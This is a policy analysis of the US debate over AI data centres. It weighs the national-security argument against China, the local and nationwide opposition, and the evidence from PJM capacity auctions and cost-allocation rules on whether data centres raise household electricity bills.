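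Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has pushed the energy argument hardest. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he warned that without more "baseload", meaning power from plants that run steadily, "we're going to lose the AI arms race to China" (Fortune, 2025). That spring he said the US was ahead on technology but "China is winning on electricity" (The Washington Times, 2025). He has also called losing the race a bigger "existential threat" than climate change (E&E News, *Burgum: Losing AI race is more dangerous than climate change*).

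Burgum uses the same argument against people who object to data centres. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026, he compared it to waving a "surrender flag" to China. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed with him, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Two months later, in a speech to the oil industry, Burgum dismissed worries about water as a "red herring" (Orledge, 2026, *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war ‘gift to the world’*). The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, accuses him of treating communities as "an obstacle to override" in *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), and notes his claim that foreign money drives the opposition.

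Trump has been less consistent. In August 2026 he said that the US led China in AI "by a lot", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). His "backwards and poor" post at the end of that month warned that China "could not be happier" with the opposition, but added that "plenty of other places" wanted the projects. He had also told reporters that it was "OK with me" if a Republican candidate opposed a data centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* (2026). A president would be unlikely to say that about a missile base he thought the country needed.

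### The argument in four steps

Politicians rarely set out the whole argument. For it to give a particular town a reason to say yes, four things have to be true:

1. Computing capacity largely decides who wins the AI contest with China.
2. The capacity has to be in the United States.
3. When a community refuses a data centre, the country ends up with less capacity, instead of the same capacity in another place.
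4. The national gain is larger than the cost to the neighbours.

The energy consultant Jeannie Salo makes one of the fullest cases for treating data centres as a matter of national security in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026). Salo argues that the US could lose even if its engineers stay ahead of China's, because it fails to build what they need. In Salo's scenario for 2030, an adversary's AI reroutes a military supply chain within hours while American forces wait for computing capacity delayed by permit disputes.

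### How far ahead is the United States?

The US has far more computing capacity than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI computing capacity added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
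| Ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest companies alone) | Just over 5% |
| Computing capacity of chips produced in 2026 | Nvidia = 100 | Huawei = less than 4 |

The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's middle estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Google's five million or so were about a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and about one million for China. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to roughly 8%, or to 13% at the top of Epoch's range. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at 11% when measured in gigawatts, presumably because China's chips need more electricity for the same work. All of these figures are uncertain, but none puts China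 close to the US. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs better ways to monitor China's total.

China's problem is chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. A shortage of the fast memory these chips need also limits how many Huawei can make. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

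Burgum is right about electricity, but a shortage of chips is what holds China back at the moment. China has produced more energy than the US since 2010, according to TIME, and that advantage could become critical if China obtained many more chips. American policy affects whether it does. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for sale there. It is inconsistent to tell a township that it must accept a data centre because China has so much electricity, while offering China the chips that would let it use that electricity for AI.

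Mistakes in enforcing chip controls can also matter a great deal. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC turned out to have made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the dies' combined computing power at the equivalent of about one million H100s, or a fifth of what Google held at the end of 2025.

### Does capacity decide the contest?

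Developers need computing capacity to train and run AI models, but a large advantage in capacity has given the US a fairly short lead. The US has about seven times as much as China, yet Chinese language models have lagged American ones by only seven months on average, according to TIME.

No single American project has all of the country's advanced computing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world total at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek's at barely 1%. It argues that the amount one project can concentrate is what counts. China could therefore narrow the gap by pooling its chips, even if American towns approved every proposed data centre.

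The Action Plan itself weakens the claim that capacity is decisive. Its chapter on innovation says that slow adoption by large organisations, not necessarily the supply of models or tools, is the bottleneck to realising AI's potential. If so, a hospital that learns to use AI well may do more for the country than another data centre.

Total computing capacity may matter more in future. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their own capacity faster than the world's total has grown because other companies hold so much of that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could expand only about as fast as the industry builds, so construction delays would slow them more directly.

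### Does it have to be on US soil?

The argument probably holds for some work. A country would not want to run its most secret intelligence systems abroad, and a rival that stole a leading model could copy years of research. The Action Plan calls for special high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. War is also a risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf, but probably would not derail the growth of AI computing.

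Yet neither administration has tried to keep all AI computing in the United States. Biden's order directed the State Department to help allies build trusted AI infrastructure. Trump has gone much further. In May 2025 he scrapped a Biden rule that required licences for chip exports worldwide, and he signed an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers*. Under the Action Plan, the US would export American chips, models and standards to any country willing to join an American alliance, so that they do not buy from China.

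Approving large AI campuses in the Gulf may well be good strategy, because selling chips to a friendly government can tie it to American companies, and an American company can control a data centre in another country. But an administration that approves those campuses cannot also say that a data centre has no strategic value outside the US. An allied country could host much of the ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions.

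### Where refused projects go

Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) takes these figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. *War on data centers a front in vital fight for AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, cites an estimate that activism has cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

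These sums don't prove that the country has lost capacity, though supporters of data centres often treat them that way. A delayed project may still open, and a developer that gives up one site can use the same money and chips at another. Saline Township refused its campus in September 2025, but construction was under way there by the following February. Opposition in Wisconsin ended plans for a $12 billion campus, according to Salo, but Microsoft's huge Fairwater site is growing in the same state. Trump also implied that refused projects move when he referred to "plenty of other places".

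Refusing a site for a data centre delays the country more when suitable sites are scarce than when chips are. Developers who are short of chips can put the ones they have in another building, but if they are short of land with a gigawatt of power available soon, every lost site means a delay. The shortage of such land looks serious in the US at present, so refusals probably do delay the country somewhat. But many of the refused projects would have been late anyway, because there are too few power plants and transmission lines.

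A ban over a wider area is harder to avoid. In July 2026 New York paused permits for large new data centres for up to a year while regulators wrote stronger standards. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards", and Fetterman warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). Fetterman's warning seems exaggerated, because the pause covers one state for at most a year and developers can build in Pennsylvania or Ohio instead.

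A national moratorium would leave developers nowhere in the country to go, so Burgum's "surrender flag" argument is much stronger against Sanders's bill than against a township board. In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, also direct their criticism at outright bans. Some supporters of a moratorium see its national reach as an advantage. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a temporary nationwide halt so that towns, states and utility commissions have time to write rules.

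### One refusal and many

A supporter could grant that one town's refusal hardly matters and reply that thousands of refusals would. The effect on the country is:

lost capacity = refused capacity × (1 − share rebuilt elsewhere in the US)

Suppose that companies want to build 100 campuses of 1 GW each. These numbers are invented, but they show how the problem grows:

| Towns that refuse | Share rebuilt elsewhere | Capacity lost | Average loss per refusal |
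|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 GW | 0.1 GW |
| 60 | 30% | 42 GW | 0.7 GW |

The first town to refuse barely affects total capacity, because 99 other sites and many spare ones remain. After 60 refusals, few good sites are left, and most of the refused capacity cannot be built elsewhere.

Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it also arises with landfills and prisons. A town that hosts a data centre bears all of the noise and loses all of the farmland, but it gets only a tiny part of any gain in national security, which it would get even if it refused. Every town can therefore have a good reason to say no, even if all of them would be better off with enough data centres somewhere.

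The US does not seem close to the situation in the second row of the table. Rosen cites a Brookings estimate that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums by May 2026, out of tens of thousands of local governments. The margin is smaller than these figures suggest, because only some places have the power and fibre that developers want, and opposition has been growing quickly.

This reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the promise that data centres make their hosts rich. If that were generally true, towns would compete for them, as some did a few years ago, and nobody would need to appeal to residents' patriotism. The national security argument matters most where the local benefits are too small to persuade people.

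### Who should pay for a national benefit?

Even if the country needs the capacity, it doesn't follow that the people next door should bear the burden. When the US government takes private land for a military base, the Constitution requires it to pay the owner. By the same logic, the developer of a data centre with great national value should be able to afford generous terms for the neighbours. Saline Township's settlement was worth $14 million, or 0.2% of a $7 billion project, so the developer could probably have offered more.

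Supporters can answer that bargaining with one town after another is slow, and that the owner of the last good site can demand almost any price. Some residents would refuse any offer, and a payment to the township may do little for the people living nearest the generators. These difficulties are real, but they mostly concern how to design the payments. Rosen, who thinks the US must win the race, also wants companies to reduce noise and build on terms that benefit host communities. The Brookings commentary accepts that the US should lead in AI, but asks whether elected institutions or a few companies will control that lead.

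### Are these data centres really for national security?

Much of the capacity in AI data centres serves ordinary business. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of the world's AI computing to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which use it for many purposes besides developing the most advanced models. Residents could fairly question whether a site that helps choose advertisements deserves the same deference as a weapons laboratory.

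The reply is that commercial data centres help to pay for the technology, and that operators can use the same chips for different jobs. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. That limits what the Chinese companies can spend on new models. The Action Plan also recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to private computing in a national emergency. Such agreements would make commercial capacity more useful to the military and Salo's scenario less likely, because the armed forces could use existing data centres instead of waiting for a new one.

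### What if racing is the danger?

Some critics reject the aim of winning the AI race. The findings in Sanders (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, begin with warnings from experts and industry leaders about "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. The bill would halt construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public. If advanced AI could escape human control, building it first may not protect anyone, and each country's fear of the other gives both a reason to take less care. The two countries face the towns' problem on a larger scale, since both might be safer if they slowed down but neither wants to do it alone.

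The Washington Examiner opinion article *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future* replies that a halt would not slow AI worldwide and would only move investment elsewhere, because China will not pause. That is partly right. Without new export limits, Nvidia could sell the chips to other countries. But China could not quickly make up the difference, because Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, and existing American data centres would keep running. A short pause in construction would probably harm the US much less than "surrender" suggests. With a pause of several years, the US could lose its lead in models, which is small. Someone who thinks the race could end in catastrophe may still accept that risk, especially if China agreed to similar limits.

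### What the argument can support

The strategic case is strongest when it concerns the country's total data centre capacity. America's main advantage over China is its supply of advanced chips, which are useless without buildings and electricity. If the US cannot supply enough of both, companies will install more of the chips abroad or wait to use them. China is short of advanced chips rather than buildings or electricity, so better access to chips could let it expand quickly. This gives the federal government a good reason to build power plants and transmission lines, offer secure federal sites, and avoid a long nationwide ban on new data centres unless it decides that slowing AI is worth the risk.

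The national security argument gives much less reason to override a particular township. To justify that, an official would need to show that the site had a rare advantage, such as a gigawatt of power that no other place could supply for years, and that the developer had already offered the neighbours a fair price.

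## Do data centres raise other people's electricity bills?

A developer can offer a township generous terms, but people hundreds of miles away on the same grid may help pay for the data centre. Their bills can fall, as Brian Walsh's coalition says, or rise, as Mitch Jones says, depending mainly on whether the grid has spare capacity when the data centre arrives.

### How one customer changes everyone's bill

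More demand usually raises the price of electricity itself. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first, so a large new customer brings more expensive ones into use. In a regional power market, the most expensive plant needed generally sets the price for all of them. Some regions also have a capacity market, an auction that pays plants to be available during peak demand, and more demand raises its price in much the same way.

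A data centre may also need new transmission lines, substations and power plants. Regulated utilities recover this spending from customers over decades, with a profit on top, and regulators decide how much of it the data centre pays.

But a new customer also helps to pay for equipment that the utility already has. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Then a data centre starts buying 2 TWh a year:

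| Extra fixed costs to serve the data centre | Total fixed costs | Fixed cost per kWh sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | 8.3 cents |
| $100 million a year | $1.1 billion | 9.2 cents |
| $300 million a year | $1.3 billion | 10.8 cents |

If the data centre adds $200 million in costs, the utility's average cost per kWh stays the same. If it adds less, the average falls and other customers gain. This assumes that everyone pays the same rate, but large customers usually pay a lower rate than households, so households could pay more even when the average falls.

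### PJM's capacity auctions

The best-documented case of data centres raising other people's bills is in the region served by PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. The region includes northern Virginia.

PJM forecasts peak demand for a future "delivery year", which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. Power plant owners then offer their capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upwards until it has enough capacity, or until the next offer exceeds the maximum price its rules allow. Every accepted plant gets the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day.

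A small increase in demand can therefore raise the total bill sharply. In a hypothetical region, plants offer 98 GW at $30 or less per megawatt-day, and the next few gigawatts cost $270. If the region needs 97 GW, it pays about $1.1 billion a year. If it needs 100 GW, about 3% more, it pays $9.9 billion, roughly nine times as much, because the cheaper plants are also paid $270.

Something similar happened in PJM. The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data centre estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

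| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | About $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | About $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The monitor compares each auction's cost with what it would have been without existing and forecast data centres. Its annual report estimates that data centres added $23.1 billion over three auctions (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the latest auction, in July 2026, raised that to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total for all four. (The first two estimates in the table are calculated from the monitor's totals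 and percentages.) News reports sometimes give a larger percentage for the same amount because they use the increase over the cost without data centres, rather than data centres' share of the total. For the 2027/28 auction, the monitor says data centres raised the cost by 65.5%, which is equivalent to 40% of the total.

The falling share does not mean the problem is easing, because a temporary cap agreed with the region's governors has held the price down since the 2026/27 auction. Without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72, and $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. Utility Dive reported the monitor's estimate that the cap saved buyers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions. But the cap did not add power plants, and PJM still fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target for 2028/29.

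The monitor's percentages should not be taken too literally, for two reasons. First, the 2025/26 auction also reflected changes unrelated to data centres. PJM began rating the reliability of power plants differently, and the auction included the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility that had previously arranged its own capacity. Second, when supply is this tight, several causes can each account for half of the cost. Removing the data centres would cut the price sharply, but so might bringing back a few retired plants.

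Even so, data centres are unlikely to have had only a minor effect. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the earlier shortfall to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" combined with supply-chain problems.

### What a household pays

Take a home that uses 2 kW, or 0.002 MW, when the region's demand peaks. If its supplier passes on the whole jump in price between 2024/25 and 2025/26, the home pays:

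0.002 MW × ($269.92 − $28.92) × 365 days ≈ $176 a year

That is a little under $15 a month, but it is the cost of the whole increase, including the part that data centres did not cause. In the 2026/27 delivery year the same home's capacity charge would be about $240. At the monitor's 45%, data centres would account for up to $108 of it. ("Up to" because some of the extra money buys additional capacity instead of raising the price.)

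The monitor also estimates the effect per unit of electricity, with a similar result. Data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale price from January to July 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). For a home that uses the US average of 10,500 kWh a year, that would be $110 a year. The estimate covers only the capacity market, so any effect on energy prices or transmission charges would be additional.

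Some households pay much less than the auction total suggests. PJM (2026) notes that this is not the total customers pay, because many suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts. A utility that owns its plants receives the higher price as well as paying it, so its customers may see little change in their bills.

Capacity also made up only about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, compared with 60% for energy and 22% for transmission, Utility Dive (2026) reported. Total costs rose by 54% that year, from $43.5 billion to $67 billion, with more than half of the increase coming from energy and about a third from capacity. Data centres probably raised energy prices too, which the monitor's $29.4 billion doesn't include, but fuel prices also have a large effect on energy prices. Residents of New Jersey or Ohio whose bills have jumped are right to suspect data centres, but data centres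 are unlikely to be the whole reason.

### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Supporters of data centres often cite *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's work with the consultancy Brattle. It compared price changes across the 48 contiguous states between 2019 and 2024. In a state whose electricity use grew by an extra 10%, the average price tended to fall by 0.6 cents per kWh, after adjusting for inflation and other causes. Wiser and colleagues explain that utilities were spending heavily to replace old poles and wires, and states with growing demand could spread these fixed costs over more sales.

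The result is weaker evidence about household bills than its supporters suggest, because it covers all growth in demand, not only data centres, and the average price across all customers. That average can fall when a large customer on a low rate joins the system, even if nobody else's bill changes. When Wiser and colleagues looked at residential prices alone, the effect was smaller and they could not distinguish it from zero. They add that utilities have tended to divide costs in ways that favour large customers.

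Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to isolate the effect of data centres on household electricity prices. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies help to fund. Data centres may choose states where power is cheap, which would make them look as if they lower prices. To get round this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, as Alvarez and colleagues did for jobs. Theirs was the length of highway planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic lines tend to follow the interstates, and the old plan should not affect electricity prices in other ways after controlling for population and economic output. They found that 10% more data centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, and calculated that data centres cut the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024.

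The 6% figure looks too high because it applies a result for 2015–2024 to the later years, for which the study's own estimate is about half as large. Also, because the highway plan never changes, the method has to compare states within a region instead of following each state over time, so long-standing price differences could distort the result. In a simpler analysis in the same study that did follow each state over time, the fall was less than a tenth as large. The study is better evidence that data centres did not raise household rates nationally up to 2024 than that they reduced them.

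Evidence from smaller areas is more mixed. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates rose slightly on average in a subset of counties after their first data centre opened. E3 also notes that Berkeley Lab found the link between growth and lower prices in most of the country, but not in the PJM region.

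These findings are consistent with the auction results, because the studies end in 2024 and the high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. In between, PJM ran out of spare capacity. For 2024/25 it needed a reserve of 17.7% above peak demand and had 20.4%. For 2028/29 it needs 20% and has 14.7%. Data centres that joined when there was spare capacity helped to pay for existing plants, but new ones compete with other customers for the plants they need.

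Both effects can appear on the same bill. A data centre in Ohio might lower the local utility's cost of wires per kWh while raising capacity prices from New Jersey to Illinois. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

### Fuel, storms and old wires

Retail electricity prices rose by 23% between 2019 and 2024, about as fast as inflation, and data centres contributed little to the largest increases. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes rising prices to volatile gas prices, spending on the grid, inflation, storms, wildfires and policy changes, with large differences between regions. The table compares some of these causes in cents per kWh. All rows except the last come from Wiser and colleagues.

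| Cause | Effect on price, cents per kWh | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Factors specific to California, mostly wildfires | +5.0 | California, 2019–2024 |
| Hurricane damage | +1.2 to +3.2, for 12–18 months | Three Florida utilities, from 2024 |
| Storm recovery | +1.7 | Maine's largest utility, 2020–2024 |
| Natural gas prices | +0.9 | The ten most exposed states, 2021–2023 |
| State renewable energy requirements | +0.4 | States that needed more supply to meet them, 2019–2024 |
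| 10% more electricity demand | −0.6 | Average of 48 states, 2019–2024 |
| Data centres, through capacity prices | +1.0 (wholesale) | PJM, January–July 2026 |

The figures cover different years and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that data centres now cost PJM's customers about as much as the gas price shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cost the most exposed states. They also show why a high electricity bill in California is poor evidence that data centres raise bills.

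### What might happen in Texas

Outside PJM, the case that data centres will raise bills rests more on forecasts. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen in Texas if developers completed 371 announced projects, with a combined demand of 38.9 GW, by 2030. Households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kWh from May to October, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which recent year's weather went into the model.

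About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and one-third from transmission charges, so making a data centre pay for its own power line would leave most of the increase in place. Allowing developers to build gas plants beside the data centres cut the total increase to 0.92 cents.

The model probably overstates demand. In it, data centres always draw at least 33 of their 38.9 GW, whereas Smith and colleagues put average use at about half the grid connection. It also counts as "announced" about 8 GW that was already operating. Excluding that 8 GW reduced the wholesale part of the increase from 1.12 cents to 0.77.

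But Texans could see much of the price increase even if most of the projects never open. With only a quarter of the announced capacity, the wholesale part was still 0.67 cents, or 60% of the full effect.

### Paying for data centres that may never exist

A developer looking for a site may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. If three utilities each add the same 1 GW campus to their forecasts, the region appears to need 3 GW. Other requests come from developers who have no customer or financing yet. The duplicated or speculative share of the total is hard to estimate, partly because each utility sees only the requests made to it.

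In PJM these forecasts already cost money, because the auction buys capacity for the demand that PJM expects. For the 2027/28 auction, the monitor found that forecast data centres raised prices by 61%, and existing and committed ones by only 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). So nearly all of the effect came from data centres that were not yet certain to be built. (The association's headline says the forecasts are costing customers $47 billion over three years. That is the total cost of the three auctions. The monitor attributed $23.1 billion to data centres.)

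Much of the forecast may still be accurate. Many of these data centres will open, and PJM will need power for them. If PJM leaves them out of the forecast, the region could be short of electricity on the hottest and coldest days. If it includes data centres that never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

High prices are supposed to solve the shortage by attracting new plants, but so far they have attracted very few. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July 2026, so nearly all the money went to existing capacity. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) says investors are wary because they do not know how fast data centres will grow or how PJM will change its rules. The price cap may also deter some investors.

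In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead would add billions of dollars in unnecessary costs and threaten reliability. Removing the data centres would protect other customers from higher prices, but it would work only if the data centres supplied their own power or agreed to use less when the grid was short of electricity.

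Mistaken forecasts are also a risk in places with no capacity market. If a utility builds plants and lines for data centres that never open, it has to recover the cost from fewer sales than it planned. Before 2024, spreading fixed costs over more sales held prices down, but in this case fixed costs would grow faster than sales and push prices up.

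## Who is made to pay for the power plants and the grid?

When a utility builds for a data centre that never opens, its other customers usually pay. State regulators moved first to change this, and the White House, FERC and Congress followed. Their rules deal mainly with the cost of wires, although energy and capacity prices account for most of the recent increase in PJM's costs.

### Large-load tariffs

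A utility recovers the cost of a connection over decades, so it needs customers who stay. If a supermarket closes, the loss is small and another shop can use the connection. But a large data centre can need hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment in a place where nobody else wants it.

Large-load tariffs, the special prices and contract terms that utilities set for very large customers, shift that risk to the developer. The data centre must pay for most of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. These minimum payments continue for a decade or more under a long contract, and the developer owes an exit fee if it leaves early. The utility may also demand collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, because developers often set up a separate company for each project, and that company may have little money of its own.

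AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because its lines there were running out of capacity. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved an AEP Ohio tariff for new data centres larger than 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85% of the demand they sign up for. This requirement lasts up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full size. They must also show that they can afford it, and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

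Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and a substation for a 500 MW data centre. Including profit, taxes and maintenance, they cost $20 million a year for 30 years. The data centre's charges would cover that full amount if it used all the capacity it reserved. The table compares ordinary rates with an 85% minimum and leaves out the build-up period.

| What happens | Minimum payment? | Data centre pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
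|---|---|---|---|
| It opens at full size | Either | $20 million | Nothing |
| It opens at half size | No | $10 million | $10 million |
| It opens at half size | 85% | $17 million | $3 million |
| It never opens | No | Nothing | $20 million |
| It never opens | 85% | $17 million | $3 million |

If the utility has a million other customers, the missing data centre costs each of them $20 a year without the minimum charge and $3 with it. But the minimum lasts for only 12 of the 30 years, so the developer would pay $204 million in total and other customers would pay the remaining $396 million, unless the utility found someone else to use the equipment. If the exit fee let the developer leave immediately by paying three years of minimum charges, the utility would collect only $51 million.

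These terms also discourage developers from reserving power they may not need. AEP Ohio had requests for about 30 GW before the tariff and about 13 GW afterwards. Some of the missing projects may have gone to utilities with easier terms, but a fall that large suggests many requests were speculative or duplicated.

The Ohio tariff also cannot stop a data centre from raising the price of capacity across PJM, because AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not own the power plants. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, does own plants, and in November 2025 state regulators approved terms that cover the cost of generation as well as delivery. From 2027, new customers of 25 MW or more will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60% of the generation capacity.

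### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the new generating capacity their data centres need, and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power reserved for them whether or not they use it. Other promises covered local hiring and lending backup generators to the grid in emergencies.

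On paper, the pledge goes further than AEP Ohio's tariff because it includes power plants. But it is voluntary and has no penalties, so a household whose bill goes up cannot use it to get money back. It also does not bind developers that have not signed. Even a company that keeps its promises could push up market prices if its data centre opened before its new power plants.

States can make similar promises binding. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts data centres above 20 MW in their own price class and requires contracts of at least ten years. A Texas law from the same year requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose whether they have made a duplicate request elsewhere in the state, and lets the grid operator cut off new customers of that size in an emergency. By September 2026, the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners saw a shift to large-load tariffs already under way across the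 states, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

That month the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). ClearView thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were doing. When a committee advanced H.R. 9340 in July, Latitude Media described the House approach as having customers of 100 MW or more pay for any generation, transmission and distribution upgrades they needed. The approach relied on state commissions, which would have to consider how to make data centres pay.

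Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, blocked the House bill because he thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026). His own GRID Savings Act covered only transmission, but it put FERC, rather than the states, in charge. It would also have let large companies pay for major transmission upgrades voluntarily and receive transmission service in return, according to a Senate Energy Committee summary.

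### Who regulates a data centre's connection?

The choice between FERC and the states is contentious because the Federal Power Act divides authority over the electricity system between them. States regulate power plants and sales to final customers, while FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. A gigawatt data centre is a final customer, but it often connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network.

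In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connections to the interstate transmission network for customers above 20 MW, and to act by the end of April 2026. He wanted standard rules, and he wanted customers to pay for all the grid upgrades they required. Customers that brought their own power or agreed to occasional cuts in supply would get faster connection studies. State regulators objected that this would intrude on their authority over retail customers.

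On 18 June 2026, instead of writing a national rule, FERC issued "show cause" orders, which require grid operators to justify their existing rules or change them. Latitude Media thought this would probably be much faster. The orders also let FERC start with regional rules it already oversees and put off some of the harder questions about its authority.

Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order left out a large part of the cost because it did not address who pays for network upgrades, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. These upgrades are separate from the line that runs to a data centre. For example, if a new campus overloads a transmission line 100 miles away, PJM may need to replace that line and divide the cost among customers in several states.

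Maryland's ratepayer advocate filed a complaint arguing that PJM was improperly charging customers for data centre transmission projects that did not benefit them, and state lawmakers backed it, according to Howland (2026), in *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*. The dispute is hard to settle because a new line usually has more than one use. It may serve Virginia's data centres and also make blackouts less likely in Maryland. Charging the data centres the full cost could overstate their share, but charging Maryland households for a line that nobody would have built without the data centres seems worse.

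### Bring power or accept cuts

PJM also needed a plan for data centres that arrive before there are enough power plants. It wanted to require large new customers to use less electricity when supplies were short, unless they were matched by new generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan. The commission said that the cuts intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

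Both objections are understandable. States and their utilities normally decide which retail customers lose power. Federal law also forbids undue discrimination between similar customers, and a factory that has operated for 40 years can strain the grid during a heatwave as much as a new data centre of the same size. But PJM was already short of capacity, and new data centres will add to the shortage.

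Accepting cuts can be a good bargain for everyone. A data centre that stops drawing from the grid for the 50 hours when power is scarcest gives up 0.6% of the year. If PJM can rely on that, it does not have to buy capacity for the site. For a 1 GW campus at the latest auction price, the saving is:

1,000 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $119 million a year

Other customers could save even more if the auction price fell. But data centre operators dislike leaving expensive chips idle, so many would switch to batteries or diesel generators, and the diesel would pollute the air nearby.

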